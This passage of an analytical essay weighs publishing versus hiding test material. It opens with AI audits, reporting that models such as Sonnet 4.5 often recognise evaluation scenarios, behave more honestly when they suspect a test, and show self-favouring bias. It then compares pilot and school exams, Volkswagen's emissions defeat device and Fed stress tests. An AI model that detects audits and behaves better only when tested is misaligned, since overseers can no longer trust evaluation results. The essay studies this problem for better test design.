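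New items from the same generator do not stop a model from recognising audits, because they change names and plot details but contain the same clues equally often. For example, a model might misbehave in 20 per cent of situations when it suspects nothing and never when it recognises an audit. If it recognises 80 per cent of audits, it will misbehave in 4 per cent of them, and a thousand new audits would give about the same figure.

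Outside testers measured how often models mention such suspicions. In scenarios from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), an early version of Sonnet 4.5 spontaneously said 16.6 per cent of the time that it was in a test, compared with 3.5 per cent for Sonnet 4 and 1.6 per cent for Opus 4.1. Apollo Research, a non-profit evaluator, found clear references to testing in 58 per cent of cases for Sonnet 4.5 and 22 per cent for Opus 4.1. Anthropic included both sets of results in Sonnet 4.5's system card.

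These rates are an imperfect measure of recognition. When AISI asked Sonnet 4.5 to tell tests from real use, the model did about as well as its predecessors. It may have become readier to voice suspicion without becoming better at spotting tests, which would mean the older models recognised tests without saying so. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the safety research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker points out that if a model shows awareness of a test in 20 per cent of cases, it is unclear how far to trust the other 80 per cent. OpenAI warns that models may stop expressing this kind of reasoning in readable form. The measures can also conflict. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, notes that this later model voiced more suspicion than its recent predecessors in Anthropic's own assessment but less in Petri, and that Anthropic seems confident the Petri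 result is wrong.

Recognising a test appears to affect a model's behaviour. Apollo saw Sonnet 4.5 behave more honestly in at least some cases where its reasoning showed strong suspicion of being tested, and could not rule out that this partly explained the model's low rate of deception. Alexa Pan likewise concludes on the Alignment Forum that such suspicion seems to make the model behave better in tests. Gupta and colleagues measured Sonnet 4.5's tendency to favour itself when judging several options. The measured bias rose slightly when they discarded runs that were unrealistic or invalid, or in which the model seemed to notice the test.

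Publishing a generator could make its scenarios easier to recognize over time. Gupta and colleagues warn that the problem could worsen if scenarios from Bloom end up in the training data of future models. Keeping the generator private would delay this, but the scenarios would still contain clues. AISI's scenarios were not public, yet they triggered suspicion, perhaps because AISI had built them on an early version of Petri and on the blackmail test.

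Testers have therefore tried to make the scenarios more realistic. For Petri 2.0, Anthropic rewrote many descriptions and added a filter that makes the auditor revise anything implausible. The new descriptions alone reduced voiced suspicion in Claude models by a median of 22 per cent, the filter alone by 37 per cent, and the two together by 47 per cent. Rates of misbehaviour mostly stayed about the same, but unrequested drastic action became rarer in several models. This may not be an improvement, because some models had overlooked opportunities that were now less obvious.

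Using material from real deployments helps more. Researchers in an Anthropic Fellows Program project gave the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code. The "realism win rate", which measures how an audit compares with genuine use, rose from 4.6 to 32.8 per cent. The rate at which models cheated on their tasks did not change significantly. *Improving audit realism with inference time compute* describes a combination of methods that tripled Petri's win rate and substantially reduced voiced suspicion. None of these methods requires a secret procedure, although companies may not want to publish their prompts and code.

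Some clues are part of what the auditor wants to test. When UK AISI ran tasks from real deployments through its own simulation software, models could not reliably tell them from the originals, but the safety scenarios the software generated were still somewhat recognisable. Anthropic similarly distinguishes avoidable clues, such as inconsistent tool output, from those that come with the situation, such as unusual authority or access to sensitive information. An auditor who wants to know whether a model would blackmail someone has to give it the opportunity, and the model will see that opportunity whether or not the generator is secret.

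## Exams and vehicle emissions tests with published content

Examiners and vehicle regulators have run tests with published content for decades. Some licensing bodies publish every exam question. Many school tests use new questions each year but cover the same skills. European car regulators tested every model on one published driving cycle, then moved part of the testing onto real roads. These tests help separate the effect of knowing the items from the effect of knowing the distribution.

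### Exams that publish every question

Anyone who wants a US amateur radio licence can read all the possible exam questions in advance. Each class of licence has a single public question pool, which must contain at least ten times as many questions as one exam, according to ARRL's *Download or Print Amateur Radio Question Pools*. The entry-level exam has 35 multiple-choice questions, and a candidate must get 26 right to pass (Chen, 2026, *FREE FCC Amateur Radio Technician License Exam Guide 2026*). Its current pool, in use since July 2026, has 409 questions. Of these, 27 are new and about 155 are modified, according to ARRL's *New Technician Class Question Pool Released* (2025), so someone who memorised the previous pool would already know more than half of the current one.

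The US citizenship test is oral, and USCIS's *2025 Civics Test 128 Questions and Answers* (2025) lists every question about history and government that an immigration officer may ask. The officer asks up to 20 of the 128, and the applicant needs 12 correct answers to pass. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *USCIS implements updated naturalization civics test* notes that officers stop as soon as the applicant has passed or failed. This version applies to people who filed for citizenship on or after 20 October 2025. In the previous version, officers asked ten questions from a list of 100, and applicants needed six correct answers (USCIS).

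Suppose a candidate has memorised a share m of the pool, spread evenly over the subject, and gets any other question right with probability g. Then

expected score = m + (1 − m) × g

In the oral test, g is close to zero for someone who knows nothing else. The radio exam offers four answers to each question, so guessing gives g = 0.25. The table shows the expected scores and the chances of passing.

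| Share of the pool memorised | Citizenship: expected score | Citizenship: chance of passing | Radio: expected score | Radio: chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 per cent | 25 per cent | under 0.1 per cent | 44 per cent | under 0.1 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 50 per cent | 23 per cent | 63 per cent | 10 per cent |
| 75 per cent | 75 per cent | 97 per cent | 81 per cent | 90 per cent |
| 100 per cent | 100 per cent | 100 per cent | 100 per cent | 100 per cent |

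An applicant who knew half the old citizenship list had a 37 per cent chance of passing. The pass mark is still 60 per cent, but the test is now longer, so such an applicant is less likely to pass by luck. Someone who has memorised the whole list will still pass, however long the test is.

With a published pool, the two kinds of tuning are hard to tell apart. No question outside the pool can appear, so a candidate who has memorised every item has also mastered the test distribution G. Drawing a fresh set of questions for each candidate does not change this. The test's validity depends on how closely the pool matches the target distribution T.

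Memorising the pool amounts to knowing the subject if the pool contains everything the candidate should know and using that knowledge means recalling the same answers. The citizenship list meets both conditions if the aim is for new citizens to know these 128 things, but neither if the aim is for them to understand an unfamiliar political dispute. Applicants also need some current knowledge, because they must name the officials serving at the time of their interview.

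Calculations fail the second condition. Memorising the current through one resistor doesn't enable a radio operator to work out the current through another. A large pool can still lead people to learn the method, because they would rather learn one formula than 60 separate answers. That protection depends on the limits of human memory, and a language model can easily store 409 answers, or even 409,000.

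### American pilots and the questions they had seen

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses American pilots, began publishing its exam questions in the mid-1980s. The private pilot exam had 60 questions from a bank of 915. *FAA Pilot Knowledge Tests* (Casner, Jones and colleagues, 2004) reports that candidates took 73 minutes on average, but the fastest finished in two minutes. In one question, candidates had to calculate how long a plane could circle an airport before it had to fly elsewhere. Answering it took more than nine minutes on average, but the fastest candidate took six seconds.

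Such speed shows that people had memorised answers, though they might have learned the material before memorising the questions to save time. Casner and colleagues therefore recruited 48 student pilots who had just taken the real exam and gave them a mixture of official and altered questions. Reordering the answers or lightly rewording the questions made no difference. But when a question required the same calculation or chart reading with different data, the average score fell from 87.9 to 73.8 per cent. On new questions about concepts in the official bank, the average was 64.6 per cent, compared with 87.5 per cent for official questions.

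The students had evidently learned more than the letters of the correct answers, but less than their exam results implied. Part of the fall in their scores may have other causes. Three flight instructors agreed that the new questions were no harder than the official ones, but nobody tried both sets on people who had seen neither. Some students may also have put less effort into unfamiliar questions when nothing depended on the result. The study measured how much their scores overstated their knowledge, but because all of them had prepared with the published bank available, it could not show whether they would have learned more if the exam questions had been secret.

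Steve Philipson, a flight instructor interviewed in *No Easy Answers*, from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), saw no problem with memorisation. He argued that anyone who memorises a thousand FAA questions knows enough to meet the standard of the test. He has a point about simple facts. Casner and colleagues recommend that the question bank cover all the facts that students can only memorise, such as that one type of airspace normally reaches 2,500 feet above the ground. Memorised answers are not enough for flight planning, because pilots will have to do it for airports that were not in the exam.

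In July 2003 the FAA stopped publishing most of the calculation questions. It released one or two examples of each type and used the same calculations with different data in the exam. This is roughly like publishing a generator and keeping the items secret. Students could still prepare for every type of calculation, but they had to learn how to do it.

The FAA later withdrew the remaining questions too. According to *Sharp rise in failures after changes to FAA Knowledge Test question banks* (Wood, 2011), they had been secret for nearly seven years by March 2011. Publishers still sold study guides containing close copies. *Airmen Written Testing* (Counts, 2013) found that 88 per cent of the pilots in one survey had tried to memorise questions and answers from such guides. The pilots also did worse on unpublished questions than in their official exams, but the difference was no longer statistically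 significant once Counts left out the most ambiguous question.

In February 2011 the FAA added many new questions without warning. AOPA's *A new knowledge test* reports that the pass rate in an exam for future flight instructors fell from 86 to 43 per cent, and was still around 50 per cent a few months later. The FAA had also changed the focus of the exam, and some of the new questions were bad, so the fall may not be due entirely to earlier memorising. After a meeting with outside experts, the FAA withdrew six questions and agreed to review 12 more that flight trainers considered ambiguous (Wood (2011), in *FAA to modify knowledge exams*). About 200 people who had failed because of the six withdrawn questions received a pass.

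Philipson warned in 2003 that people could not help improve questions they never saw. The radio examiners avoided this problem by releasing their new pool in December 2025 and asking for feedback, and NCVEC's *2026-2030 Technician Question Pool Public Release* (2025) includes corrections to several questions. The 2011 pilots, by contrast, discovered the faults during the exam. The FAA's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) describes a compromise in which live questions stay secret, sample tests are public, and candidates can comment on each question while taking the exam.

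### High scores on one school test

Teachers can prepare pupils for a test without seeing the coming year's questions if they know what kinds of questions it usually contains. *Score inflation* is a rise in test scores that exceeds the rise in what pupils know. Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991), in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, measured it in a large, poor American school district that published its schools' results. The district used a commercial test that the researchers call Test C until 1986, then switched to another, Test B. In 1990 the researchers gave Test C again to 840 third-grade pupils in 36 schools.

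Both tests report *grade equivalents*. A score of 3.7 is typical of pupils seven months into the third grade, and a difference of 0.1 corresponds to one month of schooling. The table gives the mathematics results for the median school.

| Year | Test | Grade equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Test C, the district's own test at the time | 4.25 |
| 1987 | Test B, in its first year | 3.7 |
| 1990 | Test B, in its fourth year | 4.3 |
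| 1990 | Test C, given by the researchers | 3.8 |
| 1990 | Test C, adjusted to more recent national norms | 3.7 |

Scores on Test B rose by about six months of schooling in three years, while scores on Test C fell by four months after the district stopped using it. Schools had apparently become better at preparing pupils for whichever test counted, without making them much better at mathematics in general. Results varied widely, and five of the 36 schools scored at least a year lower on Test C than on Test B.

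Leaked questions might explain this pattern. To check, Koretz and colleagues gave other pupils a second form of Test B, with different questions of the same kind. The median mathematics score was 4.8 on the new form and 4.9 on the district's form, and reading and vocabulary scores were also almost the same. Three effects could have partly cancelled out: pupils had practised on the official form, they had less reason to try hard on the new one, and teachers might have taught particular questions. But large effects would have had to cancel almost exactly in all three subjects.

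The researchers also built a test that covered the same mathematics as Test B in different formats, such as questions that were not multiple choice. Pupils scored seven months lower on it. Unfamiliar formats may be harder, so the researchers had calibrated the test on pupils elsewhere. Issues in Science and Technology's *The Hazards of High-Stakes Testing* explains that both tests were equally unfamiliar to those pupils. In reading, the drop was three months, and the median pupil did about as well on Test C as on Test B. Koretz and colleagues had expected mathematics scores to be more inflated than reading scores.

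The second form of Test B had new questions from the same distribution as the first, and scores stayed about as high. Test C and the researchers' own test had questions from other distributions meant to measure the same thing, and mathematics scores fell. Protecting the questions better would therefore have made little difference in this district. However, the comparison with the second form included only about 136 pupils per subject, and the study covered one grade in one district.

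*Source of Lake Wobegon* blames score inflation on lax test security rather than on pressure to get good results, which is the usual explanation. Nearly every US state had reported above-average scores in the 1980s, and the title refers to a fictional town where all the children are above average. Lax security is a weak explanation for the district that Koretz and colleagues studied, where new questions of the same kind did not lower scores, though it may well have inflated scores elsewhere.

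### Predictable skills and audit items

Teachers could tune to a test without seeing its questions if they could predict which skills it would cover. Jennings and Bearak (2014), in *"Teaching to the Test" in the NCLB Era*, studied the mathematics and reading tests of three US states. NCLB stands for No Child Left Behind, a federal law that made schools answerable for their test results. Each state had a list of standards, meaning skills that pupils should learn. The tests predictably emphasised some standards and consistently left out others, and a small number of standards typically accounted for a substantial part of the points.

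Jennings and Bearak found that pupils did better on questions about standards that had carried more weight in earlier years, as one would expect if teachers concentrated on those skills. The states had in effect announced the exam topics through their past tests, so Lazear's model of announced tests applies even though each year's questions were new. Still, the result doesn't prove that teaching changed because of the tests. Test writers may return to certain skills because they are central to the subject, and teachers would probably spend more time on those anyway.

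The usual way to detect score inflation is to compare results with those of a separate, lower-stakes test, as Koretz and colleagues did. But a suitable test may not exist, and pupils may not try as hard on it. An alternative is to place *audit items* inside the real test. These cover the same standards as the ordinary questions but depart from the usual pattern. For example, if a test has always asked pupils to find the slope of a line from a graph, an audit item could give them a table of values instead. Pupils who understand slope should be able to answer both kinds of question, while those who have only practised reading graphs may not.

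Audit items may also be harder, so a lower average score on them proves little. The more useful measure is the difference between the two kinds of question, compared across schools:

audit gap = score on ordinary questions − score on audit items

If the gap is 5 points in one group of schools and 15 in another, difficulty alone does not readily explain the extra 10. The second group may have prepared more narrowly, or its pupils may have had a different curriculum. Testers can check whether curriculum explains the difference by comparing schools that teach the same one.

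*Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments* reports the first three trials of audit items, in mathematics tests for three grades. Previous research had documented score inflation in these tests, so the trials could show whether the items would detect it. Despite strong biases against finding inflation, the items behaved as expected in many of the comparisons but not all, so the evidence is encouraging but modest.

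A tester of AI agents can use the same method with little extra work. If the sellers in the market simulator never change sides, the tester could add a few hand-built markets in which they do, and report those results separately. Unlike the seed, this departure from the pattern has to stay secret, at least until the test is over. It also has to change regularly, because teachers and developers will prepare for odd questions that appear every year.

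### One published drive for every car

Until 2017, European regulators measured a new car's fuel consumption and exhaust on the New European Driving Cycle. The car stood on rollers in a laboratory while a driver followed a fixed speed curve for just under 20 minutes. The curve repeated a short city pattern four times and ended with a faster stretch that peaked at 120 km/h. This curve was the only test item and the regulations contained all of it, so a manufacturer who read them knew both the item and the distribution.

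The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, tracked the consequences in its series *From Laboratory to Road* by comparing official carbon dioxide figures with fuel records from drivers and company fleets. Real emissions were less than 10 per cent above the official figures for cars sold in 2001, but around 40 per cent above them by the mid-2010s. Over the same period, the average official figure for new cars in the EU fell from about 170 to 120 grams per kilometre. If the gap grew from 8 to 40 per cent, real emissions fell only from about 184 to 168 grams per kilometre, which is a 9 per cent reduction compared with 29 per cent in the official figures.

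An unrealistic cycle can explain why there was a gap but not why it grew so much, because the cycle hardly changed. Manufacturers learned to use the tolerances in the rules, for instance by testing cars with favourable tyres and fully charged batteries. They had more reason to do this as governments tied taxes and fleet-wide targets to the official figures.

Some of the growth came from useful technology. Stop-start systems switch off the engine while a car is standing still, and cars stood still for almost a quarter of the test cycle. Someone who drives mainly on motorways still benefits, but much less than the test suggested.

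Regulators introduced a longer and more realistic laboratory cycle from September 2017, also with a fixed, published speed curve, and tightened the rules for preparing cars. Using German data, the ICCT found that the gap under the new procedure grew from about 8 per cent for cars registered in 2018 to 14 per cent for those registered in 2022. Part of that rise may have come from manufacturers overstating emissions at first, because high starting figures would have made their later targets easier to meet. The new procedure narrowed the gap considerably, but it's less clear how quickly manufacturers are tuning cars to it.

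### How Volkswagen's cars recognised the test

In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of installing software that recognised emissions tests. The software checked readings including speed, air pressure, engine running time and the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves when a car is on rollers. When these readings matched a test, the software turned the emissions controls fully on. On the road, some diesel models emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen said that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

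In *How They Did It*, Contag and colleagues (2017) examined the code in engine computers. They tested about 900 versions of the software and found a possible defeat device in more than 400. Some of the code compared the distance a car had covered over time with the known profiles of official test cycles, which was easy to do because the cycles were fixed. A secret speed curve would have made this check fail, but the software could still have detected the laboratory from other clues, just as language models detect audits from more than their exact wording.

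The discovery began when the ICCT commissioned West Virginia University to test three diesel cars on US roads with portable instruments. Two Volkswagens exceeded the legal limit by factors of roughly 5 to 35, while a BMW mostly stayed within it. When Volkswagen then offered a software repair, Californian regulators ran an unofficial variation of the standard laboratory test, repeating one phase several times. Emissions rose as the drive went on. The variation worked like an audit item because it used familiar driving in an order that the cars' designers had not expected.

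### Different drives within published limits

Europe began requiring road tests for new types of car in September 2017. A driver takes the car onto public roads with instruments attached to the exhaust. Each drive lasts 90 to 120 minutes, with the distance split about equally between city, country and motorway driving. Traffic, weather and route vary, so no two drives are the same, but the rules set limits on temperature, altitude and how sharply the driver may accelerate. In effect, each drive is a new test item drawn from a distribution with publicly known limits.

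Under the initial rules, a diesel car could emit 168 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre on the road, 2.1 times the laboratory limit of 80. Regulators later reduced this allowance. Suarez-Bertoa and colleagues (2019), in *On-road emissions of passenger cars beyond the boundary conditions of the real-driving emissions test*, measured 19 cars both inside and outside the test's boundary conditions. The newest diesels met the 168-milligram limit in regular road tests, a large improvement on earlier models. In more aggressive driving, however, carbon monoxide emissions were up to 7.5 times as high.

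That increase shows a coverage gap but not necessarily tuning. Engines pollute more under heavy load regardless of the rules, and the road test set no limit on carbon monoxide. A sudden change in emissions near a legal boundary would be better evidence of tuning, because an engine has no physical reason to behave differently at exactly the temperature where a test's range ends.

After the diesel emissions scandal, Volkswagen updated its software so that one part of the exhaust control worked fully only below an altitude of 1,000 metres and between 15 and 33°C, a range that included the 20 to 30°C of the old laboratory test. Manufacturers said such temperature windows protected the engine. In July 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that a window like this was in principle illegal, and that protecting the engine could not justify it if it reduced exhaust control for most of the year. Much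 of Europe is below 15°C for many months, so testing a few degrees outside the official range was enough to reveal the weaker exhaust control.

Euro 7, the next set of EU standards, widens the road test less than the European Commission had proposed. For cars and vans, the final law largely keeps the existing test conditions and exhaust limits, although it counts smaller particles. It also limits particles from brakes and tyres and sets minimum lifetimes for electric car batteries. The regulation, adopted in 2024, applies to new types of car and van from 29 November 2026 and to all new cars and vans a year later. Heavier vehicles follow in 2028 and 2029.

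Euro 7 also requires cars to monitor their own exhaust emissions while customers drive them. The question of what to keep secret does not arise, because the readings come from the target distribution. This monitoring requires sensors that work for years and that manufacturers cannot manipulate.

### How far AI developers resemble teachers and car makers

Diesel cars became cleaner after 2017, but this doesn't prove that varied road tests work better than fixed cycles. Volkswagen was paying enormous penalties at the time, regulators were looking harder for cheating, and manufacturers were fitting better exhaust treatment. The road test also measured cars where people drive them. To isolate the effect of variation, regulators would have had to test some cars on one fixed, published road route and others on changing routes, with the same limits and penalties for both. The FAA's exam scores are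 similarly hard to interpret, because secrecy, new questions and a new focus all affected them.

People and machines also differ in how they prepare. A teacher has a limited number of lessons, so spending time on predictable skills usually leaves less for others. An AI developer can often add training data for a test without removing other data, although narrow practice can still damage other skills, as it did in the matrix-rank experiment. A generator also gives an AI developer unlimited practice material, which pupils don't have.

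Car makers adapt to a changed test more slowly than software developers, because they design engines years in advance and must build every car they sell. A regulator who changes the test may therefore get several years of useful results before the industry catches up, whereas a software developer can retrain an agent within weeks of learning about a change. Volkswagen's code also remained in its cars, where investigators could extract it line by line long after the tests. A neural network has no equivalent line of code for detecting the test, so an investigator may have to compare its behaviour under varied conditions to find out whether it acts differently when tested.

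## Bank stress tests and the dispute over publishing models and scenarios

The US Federal Reserve (the Fed) uses a stress test to set large banks' capital requirements. Capital is shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers have to. For years the Fed kept the details of the test's models secret, partly because it feared that banks would tune their holdings to them. In 2026 it committed to publishing the models and inviting comments on each year's scenario in advance.

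### From an imaginary recession to a capital requirement

American regulators first ran a stress test in 2009. Barr (2025), in *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing*, describes it as an ad hoc measure to restore confidence in the banks. Michael Barr worked at the Treasury then and is now a Fed governor. The test became annual in 2011, according to another governor, Cook (2026), in *Statement on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test*. It has four steps:

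1. The Fed follows a published framework for designing scenarios. It first chooses a path for unemployment, then sets the other variables to fit. The framework is the generator.
2. This produces a hypothetical recession, which is the test item. In the 2026 scenario, unemployment rises by almost 5.5 percentage points to 10 per cent, house prices fall by about 30 per cent and commercial property prices by 39 per cent, according to the Federal Reserve (2026).
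3. The Fed's models combine the scenario with data on each bank's loans and investments to project its losses and revenue. The models are the scoring rule. Banks with large trading businesses also face a sudden market shock.
4. The Fed turns the projected fall in capital into a requirement.

The last step uses the bank's capital ratio, which is its common equity as a percentage of its assets, with riskier assets counting for more. The Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) gives the formula:

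stress capital buffer = starting ratio − lowest projected ratio + four quarters of planned dividends

Suppose a bank's capital ratio starts at 12 per cent and falls to 9.4 per cent in the scenario, and the bank plans dividends worth 0.5 per cent of its risk-weighted assets. Its buffer is the 2.6-point fall plus the dividends, or 3.1 per cent, on top of a fixed minimum. With risk-weighted assets of $1 trillion, the buffer is $31 billion.

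The Fed examines what a bank owns on a particular date, and the bank does nothing during the test. A bank can therefore improve its result by holding different assets on that date.

### What the Fed kept secret

The Fed described its models only in general terms at first. From 2019 it also published some equations and the projected loss rates for sample groups of loans. It rejected full disclosure at the time, arguing that banks could use the details to improve their results without reducing their risks. It also worried that banks would all buy the same favourably treated assets and copy the Fed's models instead of developing their own.

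The table compares the old rules with the October 2025 proposal, which the Fed later adopted largely unchanged. The proposed dates come from CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Sullivan & Cromwell Discusses Federal Reserve Capital Stress Testing* (2025).

| Part of the test | What banks knew before | The 2025 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario (item) | Published by 15 February each year | Draft by 15 October, at least 30 days for comments, final version by 15 February |
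| Design framework (generator) | Public since 2013, with numerical guides for two variables | Guides for more variables |
| Models (scoring rule) | Descriptions, some equations and sample loss rates | Full documentation by 15 May each year, with comments on material changes |
| Formula for the buffer | Public | Still public |

According to a Federal Reserve staff memo (2025), two variables already had guides: unemployment, and house prices relative to income. The unemployment guide requires the rate to reach at least 10 per cent. Banks could therefore predict a central part of the scenario years in advance, as the Fed's published scenarios and results show.

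| Year | Peak unemployment | Fall in house prices | Fall in commercial property prices | Fall in banks' combined capital ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 per cent | 38 per cent | 40 per cent | 2.3 points |
| 2024 | 10 per cent | 36 per cent | 40 per cent | 2.8 points |
| 2025 | 10 per cent | 33 per cent | 30 per cent | 1.8 points |
| 2026 | 10 per cent | 30 per cent | 39 per cent | 1.6 points |

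The results in the last column varied more than one might expect from the unemployment figures, partly because some smaller banks take the test only every other year.

The old timetable also kept banks from buying protection against the particular recession in the scenario, because the Fed normally tested balance sheets as of 31 December and published the scenario weeks later.

### The public test that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac passed

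Opponents of disclosure often cite an earlier American stress test, for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, that was entirely public. The two companies buy mortgages from lenders and guarantee investors against default. A 1992 law required their regulator, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight, to use a stress test to set their capital requirements. The regulator published the scenario, equations and parameters as a regulation and began enforcing the test in 2002. Each company could therefore calculate its own requirement in advance.

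Both companies still met the requirement in early 2008. That September the government took control of them and eventually provided about $190 billion to keep them solvent.

In *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2015) examined the part of the test that predicted defaults and early repayments on 30-year fixed-rate mortgages. They found two main faults, each of which caused the test to underestimate losses significantly. The regulator never updated the equations or parameters while the rule was in force, although the mortgage market was changing quickly, and the scenario's fall in house prices was not severe enough.

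Neither fault required anyone to exploit the test. If the regulator had kept the old model and mild scenario secret, it would have calculated the same inadequate requirement for the same mortgages. The case is therefore strong evidence against leaving a model unchanged, but weaker evidence against publishing it.

Disclosure could still have contributed in two ways. First, the companies could have bought the kinds of mortgage whose risk the model underestimated. They did take on riskier mortgages in the mid-2000s, but they were also losing business to Wall Street firms that dealt in such loans, so their purchases don't prove that they were exploiting the model's errors. Second, publishing the model as a regulation may have discouraged updates, because every change had to go through a formal public process. That problem comes from the procedure rather than from disclosure itself, since a regulator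 with the legal power could re-estimate a model every year and publish each new version.

The mortgage test was public and static, while the Fed kept its models mostly secret and revised them regularly, so comparing the two cannot separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of regular revision. That would require comparing a public model with a secret one that the regulator updated equally often.

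The case also casts doubt on the idea that outsiders will find the faults in a published test. In a 2002 paper commissioned by Fannie Mae, Stiglitz, Orszag and Orszag estimated the probability of a shock as severe as the one in the new test at less than one in 500,000. They concluded that the risk to the government was effectively zero. They had access to the whole test, but they relied on history that included no nationwide housing collapse like the one that followed.

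### Predictable results and temporary improvements

The Fed's stress test results were predictable even though its models were secret. In *Are the Federal Reserve's Stress Test Results Predictable?*, Glasserman and Tangirala (2015) found that the losses the Fed projected in 2013 and 2014 were almost perfectly correlated for the 18 banks that took both tests. They also found surprisingly high correlations between the losses projected under different scenarios in 2014. They suggested that the test may have become less informative as its results became more predictable.

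A bank's loans change slowly, so a bank with large projected losses one year will probably have large projected losses the next. The correlation between the two years' losses is therefore not evidence of gaming. It is also consistent with the banks' complaint that their requirements fluctuate too much. Suppose three banks have projected losses of $20 billion, $40 billion and $60 billion one year, and $30 billion, $60 billion and $90 billion the next. The correlation is perfect, even though every bank's losses have risen by half.

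Other researchers have found that banks improved their balance sheets for the test. *An Examination of Bank Behavior around Federal Reserve Stress Tests* (Cornett, Minnick and colleagues, 2020) compared tested banks with untested ones. The tested banks raised their capital ratios more than the untested banks did in the quarter that supplied the data for the test, and reversed the improvement afterwards.

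Abbassi, Iyer and colleagues found a similar pattern in the European Central Bank's 2014 review of large banks, which included a stress test. After the announcement, the reviewed banks reduced their riskier securities and lending. After the review, they bought riskier securities again, which a bank can trade in a day, but did not return to riskier lending, which is slower to change.

*Regulatory Arbitrage in Repo Markets* (Munyan, 2015) gives an idea of how large such adjustments can be. It studied short-term borrowing by non-US banks, many of which had to report their position only on the last day of each quarter. On average, these banks withdrew $170 billion from one US lending market at the end of the quarter. The study concerned ordinary reporting rules, not stress tests, but the same method would work for any test with a known date.

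In all these cases, banks could benefit from knowing the date even if they didn't know the scenario or the models, so hiding the models doesn't prevent such temporary changes. A regulator can instead use the average position over the quarter or choose the date afterwards. For the market shock, KPMG describes a range of possible dates for the trading positions. If banks learn the date only once it has passed, they have to maintain the positions they want tested throughout the range.

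### The case for publishing the models

In December 2024 the Fed announced that it would make the test more open, and banking groups sued the Fed the same month. Hintze (2026) reports that they objected to opaque models and the volatile requirements that resulted. The ABA Banking Journal (2025) quotes Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, as saying that the test also lacked a meaningful appeals process. In October 2025 the Fed proposed to disclose "all of the models" that determine projected losses and revenues.

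One argument for disclosure is due process. A bank may have to raise billions of dollars because of a calculation, so it should be able to examine that calculation and challenge mistakes. This argument holds even if secrecy prevents some gaming.

The Federal Reserve also expects banks to lend more effectively if they can work out how much capital a new line of business will require. Secrecy can deter useful lending, as in Leitner and Williams's model. But banks will still face some uncertainty about capital requirements after the Fed publishes its models, because the scenario and the economy will keep changing.

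Supporters also expect outsiders to correct errors. However, the detailed loan data that banks send to the Fed are confidential, so an academic can criticise an equation but can't re-estimate it on the same data. Each bank does have its own data, so it has the best chance of finding mistakes that affect it.

### Barr's objections

Barr cast the only vote against the proposal. His main objection, in Barr (2025), *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, is that banks will move into assets whose risks the published models underestimate. For example, suppose the Fed's model projects losses of 4 per cent on one type of loan and 6 per cent on another, while a bank's own analysts expect 8 per cent on the first and 6 per cent on the second. If the bank moves $50 billion from the second type to the first, its projected losses in the test fall by $1 billion, but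 the losses its analysts expect rise by $1 billion.

Banks could already learn something about the models from the results, since the Fed publishes each bank's projected losses by type of loan, but they get only one set of results a year. A bank that has the models' equations can test thousands of portfolios before it buys anything.

Barr also expects the comments to push requirements down, since banks will object to errors that cost them money and ignore those that help them. Suppose a set of models contains ten errors that each raise the average buffer by 0.1 points and ten that each lower it by 0.1, so they cancel out. If banks get eight of the first kind corrected and other commenters get two of the second kind corrected, the average buffer ends up 0.6 points too low, even though every correction was right.

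He makes a related argument about the extra capital that banks hold in case their requirement rises. If the requirement typically changes by half a percentage point from year to year, a bank needs about 0.8 points of extra capital to have a 95 per cent chance of meeting next year's requirement. If the changes are half as large, it needs about 0.4 points. For banks with combined risk-weighted assets of $11.5 trillion, the difference is about $47 billion. Supporters of the reform would see this as money that can finance lending, while Barr sees it as protection that will be missing in the next crisis.

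Several of Barr's other objections concern stagnation. The Fed's models need quick adjustments as banks invent new products, and a yearly round of public comments could delay them. Banks might also put less effort into their own risk management and rely on the Fed's models, which Barr calls a "model monoculture". If they all favour the same assets, a fall in the price of those assets will hurt them all at once.

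Some of the dispute was about the content of the new models. Barr said the proposed credit, market and operational risk models would have raised projected capital ratios by about one percentage point in 2024 or 2025, equivalent to roughly $115 billion. According to the Federal Reserve memo, total requirements were not expected to change materially, because a new revenue model would largely offset this increase. Barr doubted that the offset would last, because the revenue model relies on the banks' estimates, and the banks would have a reason to be optimistic.

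European experience supports that worry. European banks use their own models to project losses in the official stress tests, so they know part of the scoring rule even if no one publishes it. *Modeling Your Stress Away*, by Niepmann and Stebunovs, compared the 2014 and 2016 tests. The banks whose projected losses would have risen most under the new scenario were the ones whose model changes reduced losses most.

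Barr points out that the Fed acknowledges in its proposal that gaming will increase but does not estimate by how much. This would have been hard to estimate because the Fed had never published its models in full. He also objects that the Fed disclosed the details before deciding whether disclosure was wise. It can make them secret again only by changing the models substantially, which takes much longer than writing a new scenario.

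### What the Fed decided in 2026

The first draft scenario to go through public comment changed very little. The Federal Reserve called the final version of February 2026 "substantially similar" to the October draft and reported two revisions to make the market shock more consistent and plausible. Its *2026 Scenario Review of Comments* summarizes the comments and explains the changes. This is mild evidence against the fear that banks would persuade the Fed to adopt an easier scenario. But Barr had already placed the October draft at the low end of severity compared with earlier tests, so banks may have had less to object to.

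The Fed also decided to keep existing capital buffers until 2027, when it could use models that reflected public comments. Barr (2026), in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test*, dissented from both decisions. He saw the frozen buffers as an example of the stagnation he had predicted, because they would not account for the risks banks had taken on since the previous test.

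In June, the Federal Reserve (2026) announced that all 32 banks had stayed above their minimum capital requirements, despite projected losses of more than $708 billion. The result did not affect any bank's capital requirement, so banks had less to gain from gaming the 2026 test than they will in later years.

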